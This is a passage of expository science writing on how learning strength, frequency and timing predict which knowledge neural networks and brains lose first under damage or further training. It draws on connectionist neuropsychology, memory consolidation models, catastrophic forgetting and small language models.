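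The formula assumes uncorrelated inputs and modes that do not interfere. Saxe and colleagues checked it against simulations with 32 input patterns, whose 1,000 features came from a five-level family tree. It was a reasonable approximation for linear networks with random starting weights and for a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warned that the match for the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

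### Why noise destroys weak patterns first

The same solution allows a rough estimate of what damage does. When the starting weights are small, the two layers share each mode equally, so both weights end up near $\sqrt{s}$. If noise then adds $\varepsilon_1$ to one weight and $\varepsilon_2$ to the other, their product becomes

$$(\sqrt{s} + \varepsilon_1)(\sqrt{s} + \varepsilon_2) = s + \sqrt{s}\,(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2) + \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$$

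Noise of typical size $\varepsilon$ causes an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{s}$, which is a fraction of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt{s}$ of the mode's strength $s$. Strong modes have larger absolute errors, but these matter less because an answer usually fails when the error is large relative to the signal.

In a network with no hidden layer, modes that start from zero follow $a(t) = s(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$, so they all reach half their final strength at the same time. Noise affects only one weight per mode, and the relative error is about $\varepsilon/s$. With $\tau = 1$ and noise of typical size 0.1, the two networks compare as follows.

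| Strength of mode | Half-strength time, with hidden layer | Half-strength time, without | Relative error from noise, with hidden layer | Relative error from noise, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 7% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.69 | 14% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 6.4 | 0.69 | 29% | 40% |

In the network with a hidden layer, the mode that took longest to learn suffers most from the noise. In the other network the three modes grow in step, and the weakest still suffers most. An order of loss therefore doesn't require an order of learning. (This depends on what counts as learned. If a mode has to reach a fixed level, such as 0.2, instead of half its own final strength, the strong modes get there first in both networks.)

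If anything, the estimate for the network with a hidden layer understates the damage to weak modes. Noise also creates stray connections between modes, so a strong mode's inputs affect a weak mode's outputs. For an item that belongs equally to the modes of strength 4 and 0.25, noise of 0.1 typically causes interference of about 0.21 in each direction. That is about 5% of the strong mode's signal but more than 80% of the weak one's.

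### Scaling, frequency and the order of training

Shrinking all the weights by the same factor affects a network differently from adding noise. Multiplying every weight by 0.7 reduces every mode to 49% of its strength, so their relative sizes stay the same. A network that answers by choosing the largest output still gives the same answers. But if an output has to exceed a fixed threshold to count, the weak modes fail first. With a threshold of 0.2, the mode of strength 0.25 falls to 0.12 and fails, while the mode of strength 1 falls to 0.49 and still passes.

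Frequency is harder for the strength explanation to account for. The formula above treats all inputs as equally common. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* gives a version that lets their frequencies differ. The correlation between input and output still sets the speed of learning, but the final strength is that correlation divided by the variation in the input. Suppose a pattern shares nothing with the others and appears ten times as often. Its correlation and variation are then both ten times as large, so the network learns the pattern about ten times as fast but stores it no more strongly.

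In a linear network trained to the end, a frequent pattern is learned earlier than a rare one but is no better protected against damage. It keeps an advantage only if training stops before the rare pattern has caught up. Networks with S-shaped units are different because their outputs can approach 0 or 1 but never reach them, so training can go on strengthening every item indefinitely.

Saxe and colleagues point out that when gradient descent adjusts the weights of a linear network, the only stable end point is the best input–output map that the hidden layer can hold. Two linear networks trained on the same items in opposite orders will therefore end up computing the same outputs, provided that the last phase of training includes all the items and lasts long enough.

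If the two networks have the same starting weights and their modes do not interfere, they also end up splitting that map between their layers in the same way. Under the equations for $w_1$ and $w_2$, the difference $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays constant whatever the value of $s$, so changing $s` by changing the data halfway through training does not affect it. A mode that enters the data late starts its S-shaped curve late but ends with the same split. The split matters because a mode of strength 1 could consist of weights of 1 and 1, or of 2 and 0.5, and noise does more harm to the uneven pair. Since the two networks have the same split, noise should harm them equally.

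In this idealized network, the order of presentation has no lasting effect that damage could reveal. The entrenchment described by Ellis and Lambon Ralph must therefore come from something this network lacks, such as S-shaped units. Theorists have begun to extend the linear analysis to more realistic networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) applies it to ReLU units, a common nonlinear type that passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones.

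### General and specific knowledge in semantic dementia

Children usually learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and so do networks with a shared hidden layer. *Semantic Cognition* (McClelland, Rogers and colleagues, 2009) describes a network that learned about eight plants and animals. After 50 passes through the training data, its internal patterns for all eight were very similar. By 100 passes, the patterns for plants had separated from those for animals, and by 150, the patterns for birds had separated from those for fish, and those for trees from those for flowers.

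People with semantic dementia lose specific knowledge before general knowledge, the reverse of the order in which children learn it. In 1975, the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington reported that her patients still knew that tigers have fur when they no longer knew about the stripes, and she noticed the parallel with early childhood. Patients may later call an elephant a horse or draw a duck with four legs.

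Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004), in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, tried to reproduce the disease in a network with three groups of units. One group represented visible features, a second represented names and verbal descriptions, and a third, the semantic units, connected the other two. The network learned about 48 objects, eight each of birds, mammals, fruits, vehicles, household objects and tools. To make the objects realistic, Rogers and colleagues drew on the properties people list for real things and the features they include in drawings. Each object was a slightly distorted copy of its category's typical pattern, so it shared many features with others in the category and had a few of its own. After 400 training passes, the network could start from a picture, a name or a description and fill in the rest.

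Rogers and colleagues then deleted a growing share of all the network's connections, with 100 different lesions at each of five levels, and tested it on naming pictures. They compared it with 15 patients, who named 48 drawings in a total of 57 sessions over several years. They divided these sessions into four groups, from mildest to most severe, and the network matched the groups' accuracy with lesions of 10%, 20%, 25% and 35%, respectively.

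The patients and the network also made similar errors. As damage increased, both more often gave no name at all, and somewhat more often gave one that was correct but too general, such as *animal* for a dog. They gave the names of related objects more often at first, then less often. They hardly ever gave a name from the wrong domain, such as the name of a tool for an animal.

The network lost specific names first because they required a more precise semantic pattern. It had to produce *zebra* only when its semantic units were very close to the zebra pattern, since the nearby horse pattern had a different name. A small disturbance could therefore prevent it from producing *zebra*. Many different patterns led to *animal*, so even a badly distorted zebra pattern could still produce that name. In terms of the linear network, *animal* depends only on the strong modes, while *zebra* also requires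 several weak ones.

The same difference appeared in card sorting. At every stage of the disease, patients were better at dividing the 48 items into living and man-made things than into narrower groups, and so was the network. In drawings, three patients rarely left out features common to a whole domain but often left out distinctive ones. They also added common features to things that lack them.

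Fruits are the most informative exception. Like animals, they are alive, but they look more like simple man-made objects, and the network stored them closer to those objects. Rogers and colleagues predicted that after damage, a fruit would be easier to identify as a fruit than as a living thing, the reverse of the usual order, and the network showed this effect. The effect was even larger in patients sorting pictures. The most impaired patients were at or below chance when judging whether a fruit was living or man-made, but almost perfect at putting it with the fruits and vegetables. The results for written words were less clear, perhaps because few severely impaired patients took that test.

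A general fact survives damage if the item's neighbors in the network share it, so generality alone does not make a fact robust. If strength of learning explains both the order of learning and the order of loss, a network should also be slow to learn that fruits are alive, because this fact cuts across the network's strongest distinction. If the network learned the fact early and still lost it early, strength could not explain both orders.

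All 48 objects were in the training set from the start, and every training pattern appeared once per pass. Therefore, neither when objects were introduced nor how often each pattern appeared can explain which knowledge survived. Rogers and colleagues did not try to model frequency, although it strongly affects which names patients can still produce.

This result depends on all objects and question types sharing one hidden layer. McClelland and colleagues consider the extreme alternative, in which each combination of an object and a question type has its own unit. Learning that a canary can fly would then not affect what the network knows about robins, and the network would learn general distinctions no sooner than specific ones. Such a network should not lose specific knowledge first either, unless something else, such as frequency, had made that knowledge weak.

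Hinton and Shallice found in 1991 that damage tends to produce errors close to the right answer. They cut connections, removed units or added noise to the units' activity in a network that read words. According to Guest and colleagues, the damaged network showed features of acquired dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Hinton and Shallice helped develop an explanation based on attractors, the stable patterns into which a network settles. Damage shifts the attractors, so a word can end up in the attractor of a related word. Some patients make such errors, reading *forest* as *tree*. A network that makes this kind of error has lost the fine distinction between the two words but kept their rough meaning.

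### Regular words and exceptions

Most English words that end in *-int* rhyme with *tint*, but *pint* is an exception. Patients with surface dyslexia have particular trouble reading such exceptions. One patient, KT, read every regular word in a test but only 47% of the irregular ones.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, shows how the difference builds up in a network. He gave a partly trained reading network further practice on single words and measured its error on *tint*. Practice on *dint* reduced the error, because both words needed the same weight changes for *-int*. Practice on *pint* increased it, and practice on *comb* had little effect. Over a whole vocabulary, the weight changes for regular words add up, while those for exceptions partly cancel. The network therefore learns regular words sooner. Its final error is also lower on regular words than on exceptions,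 unless the exceptions are very frequent.

To study damage, Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on two large sets of regular items and two small sets of exceptions. In each pair, one set appeared 20 times as often as the other. He measured the total input to each output unit before it passed through the S-shaped curve. He counted an answer as correct if this total was above 2.2 where the output should be 1 and below −2.2 where it should be 0. These thresholds correspond to outputs of 0.9 and 0.1.

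The items that passed the threshold first were also the furthest beyond it when training ended. As Bullinaria removed connections, the totals shrank toward zero, and the items nearest the threshold failed first. Within each level of frequency, regular items outlasted exceptions. Within each type, frequent items outlasted rare ones. Bullinaria and Chater had found much the same in 1995, whether they removed units or connections, shrank all the weights or added noise. Noise moved the totals about at random instead of toward zero, but it still tended to push the items nearest the threshold across it first. (In language models, the answer margin is a similar measure of how far an answer is from failing.)

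This also explains why shrinking all the weights equally can still produce an order of loss here. In a large network, removing a random share of the connections into an output unit has almost the same effect as shrinking them all, because the many small contributions average out. Both kinds of damage shrink the totals in proportion but leave the threshold unchanged.

Regular items do not always last longer, however. In Marchman's past-tense networks, damage mostly spared irregular verbs. Bullinaria argues that this was an effect of frequency, not regularity, since Marchman had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. In his own network, making exceptions 20 times as frequent as regular items was enough to reverse both orders, so that the frequent exceptions were learned before the rare regular items and survived more damage.

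Regularity and frequency are hard to separate in English. Bullinaria cites work by Hare and Elman on language change, which suggests that irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often. The irregular words that remain are mostly common, so a researcher who compares them with regular words, such as *went* with *walked*, is usually comparing frequencies as well.

Bullinaria varied the frequency ratio over five orders of magnitude. When exceptions were about 30 times as frequent as regular items, light damage destroyed mostly regular items and heavy damage destroyed mostly exceptions. No single measure of strength can rank two groups whose order of loss reverses as damage increases. The fragility formula that Wang and Bagci fit to language models cannot rank them either, because it gives each task one rate of loss at all levels of damage. How fast each group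 declined also depended on whether Bullinaria removed units or connections.

Where the damage occurs can also matter. Plaut lesioned a network that read 40 words. Cutting connections early in the path from spelling to meaning harmed abstract words more than concrete ones. Cutting connections to a group of units that helped the network settle on an exact meaning harmed concrete words more, since their richer meanings relied more on those units. A word's strength can therefore differ between parts of a network.

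Lesioning very small networks can give misleading results for a different reason. If a few connections supply most of an output's input, removing one can destroy almost any item, regular or not. In Bullinaria's networks with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total input they fed into, and were offset by others. This was rare with 100 units. He concluded that a reliable lesion study may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units for the task. Many of the older lesion experiments used small networks, which is a reason for caution about their results.

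### An experiment to separate strength from time

Rogers and colleagues trained all their items together, as did Bullinaria. Their results show that strength of learning can produce both orders, but can't rule out an additional benefit from learning an item early.

A better test would give large networks two sets of random pairings, A and B, with as little in common as possible, since overlap can erase an early advantage. Half the networks would start with A and half with B. All would then train on both sets until the items in each were equally far from the threshold, which might mean showing the later set more often for a while, and then be lesioned. If only strength matters, the two sets should fail at the same level of damage, whichever came first. If early learning gives further protection, perhaps by spreading an item over more hidden units, the earlier set should last longer in both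 groups.

Zevin and Seidenberg swapped their word lists in this way, but they equalized practice instead of strength and measured the error of intact networks. Munro and Cottrell staged the training by giving some items a head start, but they did not match strengths. Matching practice is still worthwhile, but for a different question. If the early set ended up stronger after equal practice, as entrenchment predicts, and this extra strength accounted for all its resistance to damage, timing would matter only as one of the things that make an item strong.

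The experimenter could also show the network the late set so often that it ends up further from the threshold than the early set. If strength determines the order of loss, damage should then destroy the early set first, the opposite of Ribot's law.

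## Models of why recent memories are lost first

Most models of Ribot's law assume that the brain keeps rehearsing its memories after they form, and that this strengthens them. Older memories are better protected because they have usually been rehearsed more than new ones. In these models, being learned first gives a memory no advantage apart from the extra rehearsal.

### A fast store and a slow store

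*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) starts from the problem of catastrophic forgetting. A network can avoid it by changing its weights only slightly for each event and continuing to train on old material. But a single exposure then leaves hardly any trace, even though people often remember things that happened only once.

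McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain solves this with two stores. The hippocampus stores an event immediately, using patterns of activity that overlap very little, so one memory barely disturbs another. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly. The hippocampus later reactivates the event, perhaps during sleep, and each replay trains the neocortex a little more. If the hippocampus is then destroyed, only memories of events that were replayed enough times survive.

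An experiment by Kim and Fanselow contradicts a simpler theory that doesn't involve replay. Under this theory, every event leaves two traces at once, one that fades quickly in the hippocampus and one that fades slowly elsewhere. An animal without a hippocampus would have only the slowly fading trace, so it would still remember older events less well than newer ones. Kim and Fanselow gave rats 15 pairings of a tone with a shock and lesioned the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later. When the rats returned to the place where they had been shocked, those lesioned after one day showed hardly any fear, and those lesioned later showed more. Something must have strengthened the memory outside the hippocampus between the training and the lesion.

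To simulate this, McClelland and colleagues used an ordinary three-layer network as the neocortex. They treated the hippocampus as a source of training examples and did not build a network for it. They trained the neocortical network on 20 random pairings once per simulated day, to represent the rat's other experiences. They then added another pairing for the shock and kept it in the daily training until the lesion. With a suitable learning rate, the network's progress on this pairing stayed within the error bars of the rats' results.

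They also simulated an experiment in which monkeys learned 100 choices between pairs of objects, in sets learned an average of 1 to 15 weeks before surgery. Monkeys without a hippocampus chose correctly a little over 60% of the time for the newest set and about 70% for the set learned 11 weeks before surgery. Intact monkeys did best on the newest sets, at about 80%. In the simulation, every training trial left a trace in the fast store. A fresh trace had a 10% chance of replay each day, and its strength fell by 2.5% a day. By the time of surgery, the slow network had trained about 25 times on a choice learned one week earlier and 63 times on one learned 15 weeks earlier. The older choices had therefore been practiced more in total, a problem that also complicates studies of early-learned words, but here most of the extra practice came from replay.

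### Which memories survive

McClelland and colleagues reduced the theory to two equations, one for the strength of the fast trace, $S_h$, and one for the strength of the slow trace, $S_c$. Both strengths lie between 0 and 1.

$$S_h(t) = S_h(0)\,e^{-D_h t}$$

$$\frac{dS_c}{dt} = C\,S_h(t)\,[1 - S_c(t)] - D_c\,S_c(t)$$

The fast trace decays at rate $D_h$ and the slow trace at rate $D_c$. Replay strengthens the slow trace at the consolidation rate $C$, and this growth is faster when the fast trace is strong and the slow trace is well below its maximum strength. In the simplest version, the chance of remembering through each store equals the strength of its trace, $S_h$ for the fast one and $S_c$ for the slow one, so an intact animal remembers with probability $S_h + (1 - S_h)S_c$.

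For Kim and Fanselow's rats, McClelland and colleagues fitted starting strengths of 0.8 for the fast trace and 0.03 for the slow one, with $D_h = 0.05$, $C = 0.04$ and $D_c = 0.011$ per day. At first, the slow trace gains about 0.031 a day and loses almost nothing. By day 28 it gains only about 0.005 a day and loses 0.004. Solving the equations gives these values:

| Age of memory (days) | Fast trace | Slow trace | Chance of recall, both stores intact |
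|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 28 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

An animal with both stores remembers the newest event best, though the decline in the last column is uncertain because fear in the intact rats fell only slightly with time, and not reliably. If a lesion removes the fast store, only the slow trace is left, and the day-old memory drops from 0.78 to 0.06 while the four-week-old one drops only from 0.47 to 0.34. Removing the slow store instead would harm the oldest memories most, so the order of loss depends on which store is damaged.

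Some evidence supports this second prediction. *A Mathematical Model of Forgetting and Amnesia* (Murre, Chessa and Meeter, 2013) reanalyzed an experiment on mice with a genetic change that almost stopped their neocortex from learning but left the hippocampus intact. The mice forgot unusually quickly over 50 days. A two-store model with no transfer to the neocortex fitted the results well.

The table also shows that the oldest memory is not the safest. With these rates, the slow trace is strongest about five weeks after learning and then fades, because the fast trace has become too weak to replenish it. Winocur found something similar in rats that had learned a food preference from another rat. Rats lesioned five days after learning remembered the preference better than rats lesioned after ten days, when intact rats had also forgotten much of it.

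Infancy is an even clearer exception, since adults have little or no explicit memory of their earliest years. McClelland and colleagues suggest that the neocortex changes how it represents things so quickly in early life that traces stored in the old format become hard to find or interpret.

The neocortex needs little replay to learn what an event has in common with many others, and may already know it. The event's distinctive details take longer, and the fast trace may fade before the neocortex has learned them. An old memory therefore tends to keep its general outline, much as the networks with simulated semantic dementia kept *animal* after losing *zebra*.

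The rates are fitted to the same data the model is meant to explain, and they vary widely. The half-life of the fast trace is about 3 days for the rats' food preference and almost two years for people's memory of television shows. Two of the rates have some independent support. Physiologists had found that strengthened connections in the hippocampus weaken at rates of about 0.28 or 0.05 per day, depending on how strongly they had been stimulated, close to the fitted rates for food preference and fear.

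### Partial damage and rival models

Other models share this basic idea but include different components. *Memory consolidation and the medial temporal lobe* (Alvarez and Squire, 1994) uses a network for both stores, including the one that McClelland and colleagues had replaced with a list of training examples. Murre's TraceLink model adds a third component. *Tracelink* (2005) describes a trace system that represents the neocortex, a link system for the hippocampus and nearby regions, and a modulatory system for areas such as the basal forebrain. The model consolidates memories "off-line" without an experimenter scheduling each replay. It reproduces Ribot's gradient and shows how amnesia for past events can shrink during recovery, which was the other half of Ribot's original evidence.

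McClelland and colleagues argue that the transfer is slow because a neocortex that learned quickly would lose the structure it had extracted from thousands of other experiences. They found this reason missing from earlier accounts.

Murre and colleagues later derived a formula for the gradient that also covers partial lesions. They measure a memory by its intensity, the expected number of retrievable traces, and convert an intensity $r$ into a probability of recall, $1 - e^{-r}$. If a lesion removes a share $\lambda$ of the fast store and the slow store does not decay, the remaining intensity is

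$$r(t) = (1-\lambda)\,\mu_1 e^{-a_1 t} + \frac{\mu_1\mu_2}{a_1}\left(1 - e^{-a_1 t}\right)$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the intensity right after learning, $a_1$ is the decay rate of the fast store, and $\mu_2$ is the rate of transfer to the slow one. A damaged brain therefore remembers old events better than new ones only if $\lambda$ is greater than $1 - \mu_2/a_1$. In an example from Murre and colleagues, $\mu_1 = 2$, $a_1 = 0.3$ and $\mu_2 = 0.1$, so the lesion has to remove more than two-thirds of the fast store. If it removes half, the chance of recalling a brand-new event falls from 86% to 63%, which is a larger drop than for a very old event but still leaves the new event above the old one's 49%.

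This difference matters when comparing patients, especially since tests often ask easier questions about the remote past than about the recent past. Murre and colleagues therefore divided each patient group's intensity by that of healthy people who had answered the same questions. In patients with Korsakoff's disease, a memory disorder linked to alcoholism, this ratio was generally higher for older memories. In patients with Huntington's disease, it was roughly the same for memories of all ages, as Murre and colleagues had expected, because the disease seems to impair retrieval from both stores. The data were noisy, but they suggest that brain damage does not always produce a gradient.

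Nadel and Moscovitch argued that memories of personal events always depend on the hippocampus, which makes more copies of them over time. Partial damage would then spare old memories because they have more copies, while complete damage would destroy all memories of personal events. Murre and colleagues, who instead propose that memories move out of the hippocampus, object that the published curves from Nadel and Moscovitch's theory have an odd U shape and that nobody has formally fitted them to data. They concede that some of their own fits to patient data imply that a trace in the hippocampal region lasts a decade or more, and that it is unclear why evolution would favor such a slow transfer. In both theories, old memories survive because the brain has copied them more often.

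### Deleting connections and strengthening the rest

Alzheimer's disease damages connections across much of the brain, so modelers have also tried to reproduce Ribot's gradient in a network with only one store. They used associative memories, in which a single layer of interconnected units stores patterns and completes a pattern from a noisy version of it. The learning rule is Hebbian, meaning that it strengthens connections between units that are active together:

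$$\Delta W_{ij} = \frac{\gamma}{N}(S_i - p)(S_j - p)$$

$S_i$ and $S_j$ are the states of two units (1 if active, 0 if not), $p$ is the share of units active in a typical pattern, $N$ is the number of units, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the change. Unlike gradient descent, this rule does not depend on error, so it changes the weights by the same amount whether or not the network has already stored the pattern.

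In *Neural network modeling of memory deterioration in Alzheimer's disease*, Horn, Ruppin and colleagues found that deleting connections did much less harm if they multiplied all the remaining weights by a common factor, which kept each unit's average input unchanged. Neurons may compensate for lost connections in a similar way. Ruppin and Reggia then alternated between storing new patterns and deleting connections. With compensation, the network recalled its earliest patterns better than its latest ones.

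In *Effects of Compensation, Connectivity and Tau in a Computational Model*, Rowan (2011) replicated this result by storing patterns in sets of six and deleting connections after each set, until 35% or 45% were gone. Recent memories were also lost first when he silenced units in spreading patches to imitate the tangles of tau protein in Alzheimer's disease.

Compensation could produce this gradient if it permanently increases the stored weights. Suppose a network learns one set of patterns before each of five rounds of damage, and each round deletes a tenth of the connections and multiplies the remaining weights by 1/0.9. The first set goes through all five rounds. Only 59% of its connections survive, but each is 1.69 times as strong, so its total signal is still 100% of what it would be in an intact network. The fifth set is learned after a third of the connections are gone and is strengthened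 only once, so its signal ends at about 66%. Without compensation, both sets would end at 59%. As with replay, the older patterns would be safer because they were strengthened more after they were learned.

In this design, the network is also already damaged when it learns the later sets. That is realistic for a disease that develops over years, but some of the apparent loss of recent memories may be a failure to store them properly.

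Compensating for damage by multiplying every weight by the same factor requires each neuron to have information about damage to the whole network, which is implausible in a brain. *Neuronal-Based Synaptic Compensation* proposes a local method that aims to keep the profile of each neuron's incoming current the same. In Rowan's version, a neuron uses its response to stored patterns to estimate how much input it has lost. Rowan found that the choice of patterns matters. When he used only the first set, recall became much worse even at fairly low levels of deletion. Using the latest set worked almost as well as choosing patterns at random from everything stored.

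The best-preserved patterns were the worst guide to compensation. Rowan suggests this is because a small, fixed set varies too little, which adds noise to the estimate, and every further round multiplies this noise. But the first set was both the oldest and the only one that never changed, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of low variety. Rowan argues that if a patient's brain relied on old memories because they were easiest to retrieve, compensation could hasten the brain's decline.

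The model's memory fails badly only after about 50% of its neurons are deleted, whereas the hippocampal regions shrink by perhaps 10–30% in severe Alzheimer's disease. When compensation uses only the oldest patterns, the model fails at a level of deletion closer to the clinical range.

### What an ordinary network lacks

The slow store in McClelland and colleagues' simulations is an ordinary network trained by gradient descent, but their lesions only stopped replay and never damaged the network itself. If they had deleted some of its weights, the choices learned 15 weeks earlier might well have outlasted those learned one week earlier, but this could be because the older choices had received 63 training trials and the newer ones only 25.

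A language model usually has no separate fast store that damage could remove. Nor do its weights replay anything once training stops. An early item gets more practice only if later training data include it or something similar, which is likely for a common fact and unlikely for a rare one. (Developers can also mix old data into later training deliberately.)

Compensation has a closer counterpart in compression, where some methods adjust the remaining weights after pruning. But developers usually compress a model after it has finished learning, when strengthening all the weights would help early and late items equally. To reproduce the design of the Alzheimer's models, they would have to alternate pruning with training on new material.

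These models therefore give little reason to expect a language model to lose its latest knowledge first. If replay protects old memories, a fact that appeared thousands of times near the end of training should outlast one that appeared once at the start.

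## Loss through further training

Catastrophic forgetting looks like Ribot's law in reverse, because a network loses its older task while it learns the new one. Within the older task, however, forgetting tends to follow Ribot's law, and the examples the network learned last are the first it gets wrong.

### How a new task overwrites an old one

A network with only two weights can show catastrophic forgetting. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights start at zero. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the output should be 1. In task B, only the first input is 1 and the output should be −0.5.

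Training on A raises both weights to 0.5. Training on B then changes only $w_1$, because the second input is 0, and stops when $w_1$ reaches −0.5. The network now outputs 0 for task A, as it did before any training.

| Training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output for A (should be 1) | Output for B (should be −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
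| A and B together | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The network had enough capacity for both tasks, as the last row shows. When it trains on them together, any change that improves B but worsens A increases the training error on A, and later steps correct it. Training on B alone doesn't correct such changes because the data contain no examples of A.

The order of training determines which task the network loses. If it learns B first and A second, it loses B and outputs 0.25 instead of −0.5. The loss also depends on how much the tasks conflict. Learning B would not have damaged performance on A if B had used a third input that A ignores, or if B's correct output had been 0.5, which the network already gave after learning A. Large networks use the same weights for many tasks, so some conflict is hard to avoid.

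Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) note in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* that fine-tuning a pretrained language model often degrades its original capabilities, and that most remedies don't help developers who lack the original training data. Their remedy gives more weight to the new examples that the pretrained model already handles well. This probably works because such examples require smaller changes to the model's parameters.

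### Which examples go first

Networks can forget even without training on a new task. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) trained networks to classify images from a fixed dataset and recorded each time a network misclassified an image it had classified correctly on the previous presentation. Across five training runs, the networks learned and never forgot 92% of the handwritten digits in one dataset. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the figure was 31%.

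The images that the networks forgot most often tended to be odd, such as a truck against a brown background, and to have taken longer to learn. The correlation between when an image was first learned and how many times it was forgotten was 0.56. This is only moderate, but images learned early have more opportunities to be forgotten, which should lower the correlation.

Toneva and colleagues also changed the labels of 20% of the CIFAR-10 images at random. The networks forgot these images much more often than the same images with correct labels. The images were unchanged and appeared just as often, so the difference must have come from how well each label agreed with the rest of the data. Bullinaria's reading network had the same difficulty with *pint*, which is pronounced differently from similarly spelled words such as *mint*.

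Another experiment alternated a network's training between 5,000 images that earlier networks had never forgotten and 5,000 that they had forgotten at least once. Training on the easily forgotten images did little harm to the network's performance on the others, but training on the never-forgotten images greatly reduced its performance on the easily forgotten ones. Presumably, training on unusual pictures of planes helps a network keep recognizing ordinary ones more than training on ordinary pictures helps it keep recognizing unusual ones.

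Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, applied this idea to catastrophic forgetting. They divided image datasets into tasks containing different classes and trained a network on one task after another. In their main experiment, they trained ten networks for 100 passes on half of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then for 100 passes on the other half. They also used CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs.

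They defined an image's learning speed as the share of passes through the first task after which the network classified it correctly:

$$\text{speed}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \mathbb{1}[f^e(x) = y]$$

Here $E$ is the number of passes, $f^e(x)$ is the network's answer after pass $e$, and $y$ is the correct label. The bracket is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An image that the network gets wrong for 20 passes and right for the next 80 has a speed of 0.8.

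When the task changed, the networks quickly lost many of the images they had learned slowly and kept most of those they had learned fast. The correlation between an image's learning speed and the share of networks that remembered it was 0.995.

That number exaggerates how well learning speed predicts whether a single image is remembered, for three reasons. Hacohen and Tuytelaars grouped images by how many networks remembered them and averaged the learning speeds in each group. The correlation appears to describe these averages, which hide most of the variation between images. An image also counted as remembered only if the network classified it correctly at the end of both tasks, so images that a network never learned counted as not remembered, and these had low learning speeds almost by definition. Finally, the measure mixes speed with stability. An image that the network gets right from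 the first pass but wrong on every fifth pass also has a speed of 0.8, although the network has forgotten it repeatedly.

The order of loss was nevertheless consistent. Hacohen and Tuytelaars also trained some networks with a replay buffer, a small store of images from the old task mixed in with the new ones. Networks with larger buffers retained mostly the same images as those with smaller buffers, plus some that they had learned more slowly. They found similar results with other datasets, network designs and training settings.

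They also found that the most useful images to put in the buffer were usually those learned at medium speed, since a network tends to keep the fastest-learned images anyway and lose the slowest-learned ones even when they are replayed. With a buffer holding 4% of the old task, choosing images this way raised average accuracy on the two halves of CIFAR-100 from 69.0% to 71.5%. The best mix hardly changed when the next task used different classes, involved predicting how far an image had been rotated, or had random labels. This indirectly suggests that how easily an example is forgotten depends more on how the network learned it than on what the network learns next. The revised version, *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), uses a more general method of choosing replay images by learning speed.

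These results do not separate the effect of when an image was learned from the effect of its difficulty. All the images in the first task were available from the start, so the quickly learned ones were not introduced earlier. Hacohen and Tuytelaars use learning speed as a proxy for difficulty and do not compare equally difficult images that the network learned at different times. The main correlation is also for test images, on which the networks never trained. A network "learns" a test image when training on similar images leads it to classify that image correctly. The image's place in the orders of learning and forgetting must therefore depend on other images.

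This is the strength explanation applied to further training instead of a lesion. If training on a new task disturbs most old answers by similar amounts, the answers nearest to failing will fail first, as they would with noise.

### A rule lost while its examples remain

A network can lose a capability it learned early in training even if the training data never change. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained small language models with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tracked how well they learned and kept a simple pronoun rule. After "Sue cried because", a model should give *she* a higher probability than *he*. In one run, the model did so for 94% of such test items by step 925, but for almost none by the end of the run at step 4,400.

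After further training on web text, the model still correctly continued "Tom cried because" with *he*, but it scored near zero on the items with girls' names. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the model was consistently favoring *he*. The web text still contained examples of pronouns that matched the gender of the name, but it contained many more uses of *he* overall. As training strengthened the general preference for *he*, that preference displaced the agreement rule.

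Li and Sreedhar tracked the displacement with a margin, the log-probability of *she* minus that of *he* after a girl's name. In two runs, the margin fell below zero within 100 steps of the drop in accuracy. The close timing is not very surprising, since a model gets an item right only when *she* is more probable than *he*, although Li and Sreedhar measured the margin on separate prompts. The models' internal activity gives a better clue to how deep the loss went. At the point where the model had to predict the pronoun, the gender of the name became almost impossible to read from that activity.

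The role of frequency becomes clearer in comparison with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in which *she* often follows girls' names. Models trained on these stories kept the rule in all nine runs, while no model trained on web text kept it. The two collections differ in many other ways, so Li and Sreedhar also edited the stories. When they changed *she* to *he* after every girl's name, the rule failed in all three runs. When they changed just enough pronouns to make the evidence for and against the rule about equal, it mostly survived.

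They did the same with the rule that *an* comes before a vowel sound. Each edit changed an *an* to an incorrect *a*, which removed one example supporting the rule and added one contradicting it.

| Share of *an* changed to *a* | Supporting examples per contradicting one | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 67% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
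| 100% | 0 | 0.00 |

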